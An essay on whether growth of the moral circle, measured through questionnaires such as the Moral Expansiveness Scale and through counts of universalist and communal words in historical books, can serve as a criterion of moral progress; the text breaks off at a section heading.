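# Measuring moral circle expansion in text as a criterion for moral progress

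## The moral circle and the proposal to judge moral progress by its growth

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society treats as mattering for their own sake. Parents treat their children's interests this way, and most people now do the same for strangers to some degree. A hammer is outside the circle because people look after it only for its usefulness. Slaves were also outside it for long stretches of history. Many philosophers, historians and psychologists think the circle has grown over the centuries, from the family and the tribe toward all of humanity and some animals, and a good number regard that growth as a large part of moral progress.

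Researchers have recently tried to measure the growth of the moral circle, some by asking living people whom they care about and others by statistically analyzing old books. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, build on an idea they trace to Kant, that changes in how people express concern for others can indicate moral progress. If that is right, a score computed from texts might serve as a criterion of moral progress, meaning a test whose result counts as evidence that a moral change was an improvement. Its usefulness would depend largely on what exactly has grown and whether growth is always good.

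### From Lecky to Singer

The picture of a widening circle comes from the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869). Lecky thought that different ages share a moral direction, though not a moral standard. In his account, kind feeling at first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally it affects how people treat animals. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which later researchers usually cite for the idea, opens with Lecky's passage. Singer, an Australian philosopher, also argues that reasoning itself leads people to widen the circle.

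Singer's argument starts from the fact that people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it was good for me" gives nobody else a reason to accept it. A person who reasons about ethics within a group must therefore give their own interests no extra weight. The same reasoning applies to the group itself, so anyone who has given up "it was good for me" as a justification cannot consistently keep "it was good for my country". Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because a person who gets on meaning to travel a few meters may find it hard to get off before the end. For him the end is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, because nothing anyone does can matter to a thing that feels nothing. Race and species are arbitrary places to stop, since beings outside those limits can still suffer.

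In his historical cases, the moral circle grows unevenly. Plato urged Greeks not to enslave other Greeks in war but still allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. In 1790 the French National Assembly abolished the law that let the state seize property foreigners left in France when they died. The Napoleonic Code soon limited this protection to citizens of countries that did the same for the French, and France didn't lift that limit until 1819. These cases don't establish a law of steady growth, and some things that earlier societies revered have since dropped out of the circle.

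### Four things that can widen

People who say the moral circle has widened may mean any of four things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Being inside the moral circle may mean having moral standing. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), say that a being has moral standing when it is a proper object of moral regard in its own right. They distinguish standing from moral status, which is a matter of rank. Two beings can both have standing even if the interests of one count for more. Singer gives the example of English settlers who hunted Aboriginal Australians as pests. These settlers denied Aboriginal Australians any moral standing.

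Or they may mean moral concern, the care or sympathy that people feel or express, which comes in degrees. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the breadth of concern (how many kinds of being it reaches) from its depth (how much people care, and what they would give up). Concern can deepen without reaching any new kind of being, as when people who always found child labor regrettable begin to find it unbearable.

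Legal rights can spread without a matching growth in moral concern. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free adult men in Rome's territories. Buchanan and Powell report that some historians suspect he did so to collect more taxes, recruit more soldiers and keep the provinces quiet. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Crimston and colleagues mention this among their signs that moral circles are expanding, although a river is neither a person nor an animal.

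How people treat other beings can also differ from the moral status they grant them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, people in Western societies have become more willing to accept that animals have a moral status of their own, and many find factory farming hard to justify, yet most still eat its products. Singer saw a similar gap among humans in 1981. The brotherhood of man had become part of official rhetoric, but the average American consumed about 2,000 pounds of grain a year, much of it indirectly through meat, compared with about 450 for the average Indian.

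A score computed from texts is mainly evidence of the concern people express. Where writers discuss what they owe and to whom, it also provides some evidence about moral standing. By itself, it provides little evidence about treatment, since a society can adopt more inclusive language without changing how it acts.

### The argument from texts

Laid out step by step, the case for a text score goes like this:

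1. The changes that people now accept as moral advances, such as the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage, widened the moral circle.
2. When the circle widens, the widening leaves traces in what people write.
3. So a rising score for inclusion in a body of texts is evidence of moral progress.

Step 1 combines a historical claim with a moral judgment, and it can be tested by looking at cases. The hardest cases are disputes in which concern for one party harms another, because people disagree about which extension of concern was progress. Step 2 is empirical. Its evidence comes from counts of moral words in dated books, measures of how closely words for beings are associated with words for concern, and readings of whole passages. It matters a good deal whether these methods agree. Step 3 would be weakened if scores rose while nobody's treatment improved, so the most relevant evidence comes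 from comparing language with law and conduct.

Step 2 has some intuitive support. Leach and colleagues recall that Kant saw moral progress in the sympathy that people publicly expressed for the French in their struggle against tyranny. They also point to *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) and Singer's earlier book *Animal Liberation* (1975) as publications that marked a moral shift. To go beyond single famous books, researchers need a corpus, a collection of texts that they can search and analyze as a whole. The Google Books corpus, for instance, holds about 6% of all books ever published in English. Researchers use old books because they cannot survey people who have died. But slaves wrote few of those books and animals cannot write, so a corpus mostly shows how people already inside the circle wrote about those at its edge.

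### Advances that widened nothing

Abolition and women's rights fit step 1 well. Both are on Buchanan and Powell's opening list of apparent advances, along with wider voting rights, less racial discrimination and better treatment of some animals. But the list also includes the rule of law, the end of the cruelest punishments, freedom of religion and expression, and the fall in homicide, roughly fiftyfold in Europe over five and a half centuries. These are hard to describe as admitting new members to the moral circle.

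Buchanan and Powell derive ten types of moral progress from the list. People may comply better with sound norms. They may acquire better moral concepts, a better understanding of the virtues, better motives or better reasoning. They may better understand who has moral standing, what justice covers, or what kind of thing morality is. In proper moralization, people rightly begin to condemn something they used to allow, such as dueling or forced sex within marriage. In proper demoralization, they rightly stop condemning something that was never wrong, such as lending at interest, premarital sex or marriage between races. Buchanan and Powell think that growing inclusion is possibly the most important type, and most of their book is about it, but they call it a mistake to equate inclusion with progress.

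A defender of step 1 could argue that some of these cases do involve a growing moral circle. When people stopped condemning same-sex relations, gay people surely moved further into many circles. The concept of sexual harassment, another of Buchanan and Powell's examples, gave victims a way to name a wrong and so made their interests count for more. But it is hard to say who entered the moral circle when Christians stopped condemning interest on loans, and unmarried couples had moral standing all along. Step 1 is true of only some advances, though famous ones. A text score based on it would miss the others, and a simple count of moral words might well fall when people stop moralizing about something harmless.

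People also disagree about what makes even the famous cases progress. Ruth Macklin, in a 1977 paper that Musschenga and Meynen quote, argued that an area of human activity, such as technology, can progress by its own criteria without the change being good for mankind on the whole. The same caution applies to the moral circle. Concern for others could grow, and count as progress in that area, while it remained unclear whether the change was good overall.

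In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) holds that progress in moral belief is a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have, and that progress in practice is acting on that grasp or building it into institutions. In her model case, as Buchanan and Powell describe it, people notice that they have arbitrarily limited the idea of equality to relations among men, when it also applies between men and women. The moral circle widens in this case, but on her account the change is progress because of the insight. An increase in warm feeling without such insight would not count as progress, however strongly it showed up in print.

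Buchanan and Powell find this too narrow as well, because a better idea of responsibility, such as one that takes account of what a wrongdoer knew and intended, does more than apply an old concept to new cases. *The dynamics of moral progress*, a reply to Moody-Adams, objects instead that changes in belief and in institutions are too entangled to separate, and that the main driver of moral progress is change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people act. If so, books record one part of the process and may contain little evidence of what drove it.

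### When wider is worse

Some moral advances do not widen the circle. Buchanan and Powell's more damaging point is that the circle can also widen without moral progress, and that shrinking it can be progress. Suppose a community comes to see that a sacred object has no interests of its own, and so its circle contracts. If reverence for the object had imposed heavy burdens on people or animals, the contraction is moral progress. They say the same about removing organisms that feel nothing, rivers and mountains from the circle. Fetishism, by which they mean crediting material objects with human or superhuman powers, expands the circle but is an error, and in some cases a harmful one.

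Singer sees less danger here. Responding to the ecologist Aldo Leopold's proposal to extend ethics to the land, he argues that giving trees and mountains equal consideration leads to the same results as leaving them out, because they have no preferences to consider. That holds for someone who reasons as Singer does. But a person who believes that a mountain has interests will weigh them against the interests of other beings, and some other being may be worse off as a result. On this point Buchanan and Powell have the stronger argument.

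Corporations raise a similar problem in law. Courts let a company own property, sue and enforce contracts, and lawyers call it a legal person. By Singer's test, a company has no welfare, because only its owners, workers, customers and neighbors can feel the effects of what helps or harms it. Granting it a further right may be useful or harmful, but neither outcome shows that anyone has come to care about a being they used to ignore, even though the class of rights-holders has formally grown.

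These cases appear in the measurements. Leach and colleagues track 84 words for beings and things, and 14 of the words name parts of the environment, including "river", "lake", "mountain" and "planet". People with different views of moral progress would interpret the same score differently. A reader who sides with Leopold will count growing concern for the environment as progress in its own right. Singer could count it too, but only as far as it protects the animals that live there and the people who enjoy the place. Buchanan and Powell would want to know what was sacrificed for it, and by whom.

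Buchanan and Powell allow that, even among humans, inclusive commitments might grow so strong that people neglect what they owe to members of their own group. They note that liberal nationalists and cosmopolitans agree that all people have equal moral worth but disagree about what follows from it.

### Inclusion as a fallible sign

Defenders of the score can reasonably reply that it only has to indicate moral progress, not define it. Singer calls the worldwide advance of animal-welfare laws "an indication of moral progress" in *Moral Progress and Animal Welfare*, a column on the commentary site Project Syndicate. An indication can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The sacred objects and the moneylenders therefore don't refute the proposal, but they do make the score less reliable, by an amount that still has to be determined.

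Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the form of the answer. Write A for "this moral change was an advance" and W for "this moral change widened the circle". Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid W)}{P(\text{not }A\mid W)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(W\mid A)}{P(W\mid \text{not }A)}$$

The left side is the odds that a moral change was an advance, given that it widened the circle. Those odds equal the odds before knowing that it did, multiplied by the ratio of how often advances widen the circle to how often other moral changes do. In a hypothetical case where 80% of advances and 20% of other changes widen the circle, the ratio is 4, and even odds become four to one. If 60% of other changes widen it, the ratio drops to 1.33, and the probability of an advance rises only from 50% to about 57%.

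Step 1 of the argument concerns only the numerator of that last fraction. A list of celebrated reforms, however long, can't be used to estimate the denominator. That would require going through moral changes that were mistaken or neutral and counting how many of them also widened the circle. This also doesn't yet account for texts that show a widening where none took place.

Buchanan and Powell offer the defender some support. They think wrongful exclusion may often be worse than wrongful inclusion, since a being with real interests suffers when others treat it as a thing, whereas treating a thing as a being is often only wasteful. That is a reason to lean toward inclusion when in doubt. But it concerns how bad each kind of mistake is and doesn't change how often each occurs, so the growth of the moral circle is still poor evidence of moral progress.

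A text score has to be validated against some list of accepted moral advances, so any errors in the list will carry over to the score. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the score to correct current opinions, because the list may reflect the same opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Dale Jamieson holds that any plausible index of moral progress must count the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the empowerment of marginalized groups and respect for animals and nature. He concedes that this choice may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. The philosopher Michael Huemer points to the decline of torture, slavery, war and colonialism over recent centuries, and argues that the best explanation of such a coherent shift is that liberal values are true. Someone who doubts those values could reply that a liberal chose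 the trends. Buchanan and Powell warn against accounts that fix the content of moral progress in advance, because people are fallible.

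## Questionnaires that score whom people include

The most direct way to find out who is in someone's moral circle is to ask them, and psychologists have been doing so since at least the 1990s. Their questionnaires are useful for studying old books because they provide lists of beings to look for and a ranking of those beings by living people. A text score computed from recent books ought to roughly reproduce that ranking.

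### In or out

In the early studies, people got a list of beings and either circled the ones they included or crossed out the ones they excluded. Although these tasks are logically equivalent, Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, found in three studies that people who decided whom to exclude ended up with larger circles than those who decided whom to include. They also later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment, an effect Laham traced statistically to the size of their circles.

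A likely explanation is that people leave a being they are unsure about where the task starts it, which is inside the circle in the exclusion task and outside it in the inclusion task. If so, people are unsure about many beings, and a yes-or-no answer can't record that doubt. The effort of the task also seems to matter. Crimston and colleagues describe a later experiment by Laham in which people who had to name three members of their moral circle then reported larger circles than people who had to name fifteen. There is probably no neutral way to ask how big someone's circle is, so comparisons between years or countries are only reliable if the wording stays the same.

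Another format uses a single question. In *Going in, moral, circles*, Han and Graham had students mark the outer limit of their circle on sixteen steps, a measure taken from Waytz and colleagues. The steps run from immediate family through "all mammals" to all things in existence. The question is quick to answer, but it only suits people whose circles grow in that order, so someone who cares about dogs but not about foreigners has no step to choose.

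### Thirty beings in four zones

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, designed the Moral Expansiveness Scale to record degrees of concern for a wide range of beings. Respondents place each of thirty entities in one of four zones:

| Zone | Points | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | 3 | "highest level of moral concern and standing", with an obligation to ensure their welfare and a sense of personal responsibility |
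| Outer circle | 2 | "moderate moral concern and consideration", with obligation and responsibility "greatly reduced" |
| Fringes of moral concern | 1 | "minimal moral concern and standing", with no obligation or personal responsibility |
| Outside the moral boundary | 0 | "no moral concern or standing"; feeling concern would be "extreme or nonsensical" |

The entities fall into ten categories of three. In the American version, family and friends are a family member, a close friend and a partner. The ingroup is an American citizen, somebody from the neighborhood and a co-worker, and the outgroup is a foreign citizen, a member of the opposing political party and somebody with different religious beliefs. The "revered" are the president, a soldier and a charity worker. The "stigmatized" are, in the scale's words, a "homosexual", a "mentally challenged individual" and a refugee. The villains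 are a murderer, a terrorist and a child molester. The highly sentient animals are a chimpanzee, a dolphin and a cow, and the less sentient ones are a chicken, a fish and a bee. The last two categories are plants (a redwood, an apple tree, a rose bush) and the environment (a coral reef, an old-growth forest, the Grand Canyon). The researchers dropped an eleventh category, objects such as rocks, because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of a rock.

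Adding up the points gives a total between 0 and 90. In the first sample, 117 Americans recruited online, the average was 44.2 and the standard deviation 12.3. Family and friends came first with 8.90 of a possible 9 points, followed by the ingroup, the revered, the stigmatized, the outgroup, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and plants. Villains came last with 1.10 points, less than half the score for plants, so respondents apparently think that a human being can forfeit moral concern.

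The researchers guaranteed a small part of this ranking by removing respondents who scored villains above family or the ingroup. They judged that these people weren't engaging with the task, though some may have been answering sincerely. However, they dropped only nine people from the first sample, some for failing attention checks, and the rule doesn't explain why villains ranked below plants.

The thirty items hang together well by the usual standard, Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.92. Alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and on the average correlation between them, *r̄*. In its standardized form it is

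$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With thirty items, an alpha of 0.92 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.28. The scale could therefore have a high alpha and still measure several different things, and the correlations between categories suggest that it does. Concern for highly sentient animals correlated strongly with concern for less sentient ones (0.81), as did concern for plants with concern for the environment (0.78). Concern for the outgroup and concern for the environment were barely related (0.15, which could be chance).

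### What a high score predicts

To test whether people with high totals would also give something up, the researchers asked 119 Americans in one study to weigh national goals against global ones, such as better American hospitals against medicines for people abroad who can't afford them. Higher scorers tended to favor the global goals, with correlations of 0.42 when the beneficiaries were human and 0.44 when they were animals or the environment. They also said they were more willing to give a kidney to someone outside the family (a correlation of 0.25).

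In a harsher test, 289 respondents imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group unless one volunteer died instead. For each of eight groups, ranging from people in their hometown to prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs, they said how many would have to be facing death before they would volunteer, or that they never would. Scores on the scale correlated with overall willingness to volunteer at 0.25. Empathic concern and identification with all humanity had slightly higher correlations (0.28 each), but mostly because of the human groups, whereas the scale showed some association with nearly every group. When Crimston and colleagues controlled for seventeen other measures, including those two, the scale still made a small contribution, explaining a further 2% of the differences between people.

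The correlation is also somewhat circular. Placing a being in the inner circle already means accepting an obligation to ensure its welfare, so it isn't surprising that people who accept many obligations say they would make sacrifices. The original instructions even contained the word "sacrifice". The researchers removed it for the later studies, and the correlation remained in two smaller samples (0.27 and 0.23).

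Only the last study measured behavior. While filling in the questionnaire, 89 Australian psychology students each received a note about the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals. Those who wanted to know more read about Tommy, a captive chimpanzee, and about possible costs to people, such as disruption to farming. They could then type a letter of support, for no extra course credit. Each additional point on the scale was associated with 6% higher odds of writing (confidence interval 0% to 11%), so a student one standard deviation above another had roughly twice the odds. The team's later review calls this "volunteering", which is too strong a word for typing a letter in the laboratory on behalf of one chimpanzee.

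Better evidence on conduct comes from people who had already made large sacrifices. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (people committed to helping impartially and with the greatest possible impact) and 176 demographically similar adults. Both altruistic groups scored higher than the comparison group. This doesn't show whether the wider moral circle came before the altruism, since donating a kidney might itself widen someone's circle, or at least change how they think they should answer.

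### The short form

Placing thirty entities takes time, so Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the scale to ten entities and called it the MESx. They gave the full scale to 143 people and used factor analysis to choose the entity in each category that best represented the other two. The ten entities are a family member, a citizen of one's country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity worker, a mentally challenged individual, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree.

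The team then randomly assigned 518 Americans to the full or the short version. The short form predicted willingness to die for others about as well as the full one (0.27 versus 0.24). It predicted support for human causes abroad less well (0.19 versus 0.31), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The short form's alpha was 0.84 in the first sample, compared with 0.94 for all thirty items, but some drop is inevitable with a third of the items.

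Later results for the short form are less reassuring. Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, found an alpha of 0.76 among 288 Australian students but 0.58 among 197 Americans, below the usual minimum of about 0.7. By the formula above, 0.58 on ten items means an average correlation of roughly 0.12, so concern for murderers, dolphins and fellow citizens hardly formed a single trait in the American sample. The full scale has held up better, with an alpha of 0.92 among 341 Australian students in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*.

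The short form was also meant to be less political than the full scale. In the 2018 comparison, economic conservatives scored lower on the full scale (−0.25) but not detectably lower on the short one (−0.08). The team attributed the difference to dropping divisive entities such as refugees and national leaders. But Song and colleagues found small negative correlations between short-form scores and economic conservatism in both of their samples (−0.15 and −0.16), so the short form is not politically neutral.

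A person's score also varies over time. Among 307 people who took the short form twice, five weeks apart, the two scores correlated at 0.61. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would therefore score, on average, only about 0.6 standard deviations above it the second time. Part of this variation is noise, and part may be mood or circumstance. Song and colleagues found that people who had just seen the Earth from space in virtual reality scored higher on a reworded thirty-entity version. Group averages vary too. Two of the 2016 samples averaged 44.2 and 54.1, although both were American, recruited through the same website and given the same instructions. That gap is far too large to be chance in samples of over a hundred people, but it isn't evidence of moral progress.

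### Two people with the same total

Suppose Ruth is devoted to her family and her country, and Dan cares most about animals and strangers. Both are invented, but their answers are possible. The first column of numbers gives the averages Crimston and colleagues found in 2016.

| Category (0–9 points) | Average | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 | 9 | 9 |
| Ingroup | 6.40 | 9 | 3 |
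| Revered | 5.39 | 9 | 2 |
| Stigmatized | 5.35 | 5 | 6 |
| Outgroup | 4.52 | 3 | 6 |
| Highly sentient animals | 3.85 | 3 | 8 |
| Environment | 3.53 | 3 | 3 |
| Less sentient animals | 2.64 | 1 | 6 |
| Plants | 2.52 | 2 | 1 |
| Villains | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **44.20** | **44** | **44** |

Ruth and Dan have the same total, which is almost exactly the average. But Ruth gives 7 points to the outgroup and the two animal categories combined, and Dan gives them 20. They would probably vote differently on foreign aid and factory farming. If a country of people like Ruth became a country of people like Dan over a century, its average score wouldn't change, although most people would think its morality had changed in an important way.

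The total also mixes how many beings a respondent includes with how much moral concern each one gets. A respondent can reach 44 by putting fourteen beings in the inner circle, one in the outer circle and the other fifteen outside. Another can reach it by putting fourteen in the outer circle and sixteen on the fringes, excluding none. Moving a being from outside to the fringes adds one point, as does moving it from the outer circle to the inner one, but only the first move enlarges the moral circle in Singer's sense.

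Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, had 151 children aged 4 to 10 place 24 pictures on a mat with three rings, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. Average concern didn't change with age, but younger children used the two extremes more, and older ones cared at least a little about more things. Each child then got six stickers and could leave some for children who might get none. With age held constant, average concern for humans other than villains weakly predicted how many stickers they gave away (0.17), but average concern for all 24 entities didn't. Including animals and objects made the score worse at predicting kindness to other children.

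One remedy is to report each category separately, as Law and colleagues do. Another is to score how steeply concern falls from the closest entities to the most distant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, gave 301 people in China a version with eighteen human entities, grouped the entities into four layers by factor analysis, and subtracted average concern for the fringe layer from average concern for the inner one. People who identified more with all humanity had a smaller gap (−0.37). Nearly everyone gave high scores to those closest to them, so the gap mostly reflected the fringe score, with which it correlated at −0.89. It still measures something clearer than the sum does.

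How high a moral outlook can score depends on which entities are on the list. Eighteen of the thirty are human, six are animals and six are plants or places, and a rose bush can add as many points as a refugee. A respondent who agrees with Singer that only beings with feelings have interests would put the plants and places outside the moral circle, and could score at most 72 out of 90. On Buchanan and Powell's view, a respondent who earns the other 18 points might be making a mistake.

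### Approved answers

Respondents may overstate their concern, because they know that caring about refugees and disabled people sounds better than not caring. They can even put all thirty entities in the inner circle. Fixed-budget questions prevent this by requiring respondents to take concern from one being to give it to another. Crimston and colleagues checked for flattering answers by also giving 584 people a standard test of social desirability, with items such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Scores on this test correlated with scores on the short form at only 0.09, and the researchers concluded that self-presentation shouldn't be a great concern.

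That conclusion is too strong, because the test picks out individuals who flatter themselves more than others do. If nearly everyone in a sample overstates their concern for refugees by about the same amount, the correlation will be close to zero and the average will still be too high. This may not matter much when comparing people within one sample, but it matters a lot when measuring moral progress, because the approved answer can change over time, and scores would then rise even if nobody cared any more than before.

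### What text researchers can take from the scales

Leach and colleagues drew on the scale's entities when they chose words to track in books. Researchers can also check text measures against the scale's average ranking. A sensible measure of concern in recent writing should rank family above foreigners, foreigners above fish, and murderers near the bottom.

The ends of this ranking are solid, but its middle isn't. Highly sentient animals scored slightly above the environment in 2016 but below it on the full scale in the 2018 comparison, so it would be unwise to reject a text measure for ranking forests above cows. A group's rank also depends on the example used. Stigmatized people, relabeled "marginalized", came fourth of ten as a category in 2018 but second on the short form, where a mentally challenged individual represents the whole category. Passing the check shows only that a measure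 orders beings roughly correctly for the present. The measure could still get the changes since 1850 wrong, and there are no questionnaires from 1850 to test it against.

None of the thirty entities on the list is identified by race or sex, so it has no counterpart to abolition or women's suffrage, the best examples of a widening circle. The list also omits fetuses, although the 2016 paper opens by citing them and the abortion debate as a case of beings at the margin of moral concern. A respondent who would put a fetus in the inner circle gets no points for it. Because opposition to abortion is more common among conservatives, this omission may partly explain their lower scores. A list with fetuses in place of rose bushes might well show a smaller political gap, or none.

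## Counting moral words in books

The simplest way to analyze old books is to count their words. A dictionary measure is the percentage of words in a corpus that appear on a fixed list of words standing for some idea. Calculating it separately for each year of publication gives a yearly series.

The largest study of this kind found that words related to universal morality became rarer between 1800 and 2000. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the moral circle shrank during the two centuries in which slavery ended and women won the vote. Leach and colleagues, who used word embeddings instead of counts, found that moral concern grew, so the choice of measure matters.

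### Universalist and communal words

The list comes from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which the psychologists Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt created in 2009. It is based on their theory that people's moral concerns rest on five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each foundation has virtue words and vice words, such as "compassion" and "cruel*" for care. The asterisk marks a stem, so "cruel*" also matches "cruelty".

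The economist Enke (2020), in *Moral Values and Voting*, sorted four of the foundations into two halves. Care and fairness are universalist, because they apply to people whoever they are. Loyalty and authority are communal, because they concern particular groups or relationships. Enke left out purity, which has no direct bearing on this distinction. In its simplest form, the score for a language *l* in a year *t* is

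$$\text{universalism}_{l,t}=(\%\text{ universalist words})_{l,t}-(\%\text{ communal words})_{l,t}$$

Enke, who used a version of this score to compare American politicians, warns that it measures which kinds of values people emphasize, not who is "more moral".

Here is an invented passage of 25 words:

> Slaves have no rights, and the law allows any cruelty. Their owners honor their fathers and pray together. We protest, because slaves can suffer too.

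The universalist words are "rights", "cruelty" and "suffer", which make up 12% of the passage. The communal words are "law", "honor", "fathers", "together" and "protest", which make up 20%. The score is therefore −8 percentage points, so this plea on behalf of slaves counts as communal.

An invented 16-word defense of slavery scores +25: "Slavery keeps the peace. The slave is safe, and a kind owner protects him from harm." It has four universalist words ("peace", "safe", "protects" and "harm") and no communal ones. These passages were contrived to get misleading scores. Over millions of books such errors might cancel out, but only if they raise and lower scores about equally, and by about the same amount in 1800 as in 2000.

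### Two centuries in six languages

*On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) applied the score to Google's scanned books in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. The English list has 96 universalist and 134 communal entries, and professional translators produced the versions in the other languages. The paper reports a total of 15 million books, but a table in its appendix adds up to only about 5.3 million for the same languages and years, which is still enough for counting common words.

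Between the first decade of the nineteenth century and the last decade of the twentieth, the score fell by 2 to 3 standard deviations in every language. Universalist words became rarer in every language, while communal words became more common in American and British English, French and Spanish and stayed roughly flat in German and Italian. In American English, universalist words fell from 0.39% of all words to 0.33%, and communal words rose from 0.65% to 0.72%.

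The standard deviation in "2 to 3 standard deviations" measures how much a language's own score varied over the 201 years. A perfectly steady decline of any size would come to about 3.3 standard deviations on this scale, so the figure is good evidence of a persistent trend but little guide to its size. In American English the score fell from −0.26 to −0.39, which means that a reader in the 1990s met one fewer universalist word and one more communal word in roughly every 1,500 words.

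To give a sense of scale, Jetter compares the 15% drop in universalist words in American books over two centuries with the difference between two inaugural addresses. These words made up 1.27% of Barack Obama's 2013 address and 1.03% of Donald Trump's in 2017, a drop of 19%. But in a speech of Trump's length, about 1,400 words, that difference amounts to three or four words.

In American English, British English, French and Italian, the score turned back up in the second half of the twentieth century. Jetter suggests that this may be why so many commentators believe the circle is expanding, since universalist language has grown within their lifetimes. In Enke's count of speeches in the US Congress, universalist language also gained ground from the mid-1960s to 2000, then lost some. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) likewise finds that words about harm and care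 rose sharply in English-language books after 1980. These studies use related word lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Jetter also tested whether the long decline came from a few words or from a change in the kinds of books Google had scanned. The decline remained without the three most frequent universalist words in each language. It also remained in a random sample limited to 6,000 books a year and in a separate collection of fiction. The journal version, Jetter (2026), reports the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. The discussion paper had left those languages out because early books were so scarce (722 in Russian, 248 in Chinese and 84 in Hebrew for 1800 to 1819), so they probably add less evidence than three more languages normally would. Still, the decline is clearly a real feature of the word counts, though its meaning remains an open question.

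### Reason and religion

Singer expected reasoning to widen the moral circle. To look for signs of this, Jetter used causal words such as "because" and "effect" as a measure of reasoning. In American English, the share of causal words rose from about one word in 100 to one in 75. Religious words fell from about one in 100 to one in 435.

Jetter then compared changes from one year to the next, allowing for differences between languages and for events that affected all of them in the same year. A 10% rise in causal words was associated with a fall of nearly 6% in the universalism score. Most of this fall is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence against Singer than it appears. In the discussion paper, when causal words rose by 10%, universalist and communal words each rose by about 6.1%. Communal words are about twice as common in English, so when both groups grow by the same proportion, the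 gap widens and the score falls. The journal version reports a stronger link with communal words than with universalist ones, which would be a more substantial result.

Even then, part of the link comes from words that the lists share. "Obey", "control", "comply" and "permit" appear in both the English causal list and the English communal list, although a footnote in the discussion paper says that the English lists don't overlap. If authors used "control" more often in a given year, the measures of "reason" and "communalism" would both rise.

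Religious words had a weaker association in the other direction. A 10% rise in their frequency went with a 0.3% to 0.4% rise in the score, mainly because communal words became slightly rarer. Jetter presents all of these associations as correlations and doesn't claim that reason or religion caused the changes in the score.

### Values without beings

The most serious problem for a study of the moral circle is that few words on the list identify who is inside the circle. The universalist half has no words for people except a few for wrongdoers, such as "warlord" and "bigot". Neither half has words for animals. "Rights" counts the same whether an author means the rights of slaves or of slaveholders, and "protect" would still count in a book that argued for protecting only one's own countrymen.

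The beings that do appear are mostly in the communal half, and some of them are exactly the outsiders whom a growing circle should take in. "Foreigner" and "immigrant" are there, under the vices of loyalty, so a wave of sympathetic books about immigrants could lower the score. By the English list, some ordinary phrases come out like this:

| Phrase | Universalist words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
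| "welcome the immigrant" | 0 | 1 |
| "an end to segregation" | 0 | 1 |
| "defy an unjust law" | 1 | 2 |
| "individual rights" | 1 | 1 |
| "love thy neighbor" | 0 | 0 |
| "a constant temperature" | 1 | 0 |
| "the control group" | 0 | 2 |
| "in order to" | 0 | 1 |

The word list counts "segregation" as a virtue of loyalty, while "segregate*" appears in both halves of the list and so cancels out. The list includes neither "slave" nor "freedom". It also omits "love" and "neighbor", which probably helps explain why the New Testament, with 0.26% universalist words, scores below the average American book.

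The last two phrases in the table may matter most for the trend. "Control", "group", "class", "status", "position" and "order" are common in scientific and administrative prose, and Jetter notes that scientific writing became much more common in the twentieth century. Part of the rise in communal words could therefore be due to an increase in textbooks. The decline in fiction suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because novels contain little scientific or administrative prose.

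The program also counts words for vices together with words for virtues. In American English the most frequent universalist word is "war", which supplies about a tenth of all universalist matches, and "wound*" comes third, so a military history can score higher than a treatise on kindness. This makes a decline hard to interpret, because authors might write less about cruelty when there is less of it, or when fewer of them object to it. The program ignores negation too, so "no compassion" and "great compassion" each add one match.

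Combining foundations can also hide changes. According to *Changing morals*, Wheeler and colleagues' summary of their own results in The Conversation, respecting authority became less important over the twentieth century while loyalty to country and family became steadily more important. The communal half adds these two foundations together, and authority has more chances to match because its list is longer (82 entries against 52 for loyalty). Enke corrected for such imbalances by averaging the frequencies of the virtue words and of the vice words within each foundation, so that every foundation counted equally. Jetter used plain percentages without this correction.

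Universalist words might also have declined because authors moralized less in general. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, found that general moral terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" became rarer in American books during the twentieth century. Communal words didn't decline, which counts against this explanation, but only weakly if many of the added communal words were "group" and "control".

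### Which words, in which century and language

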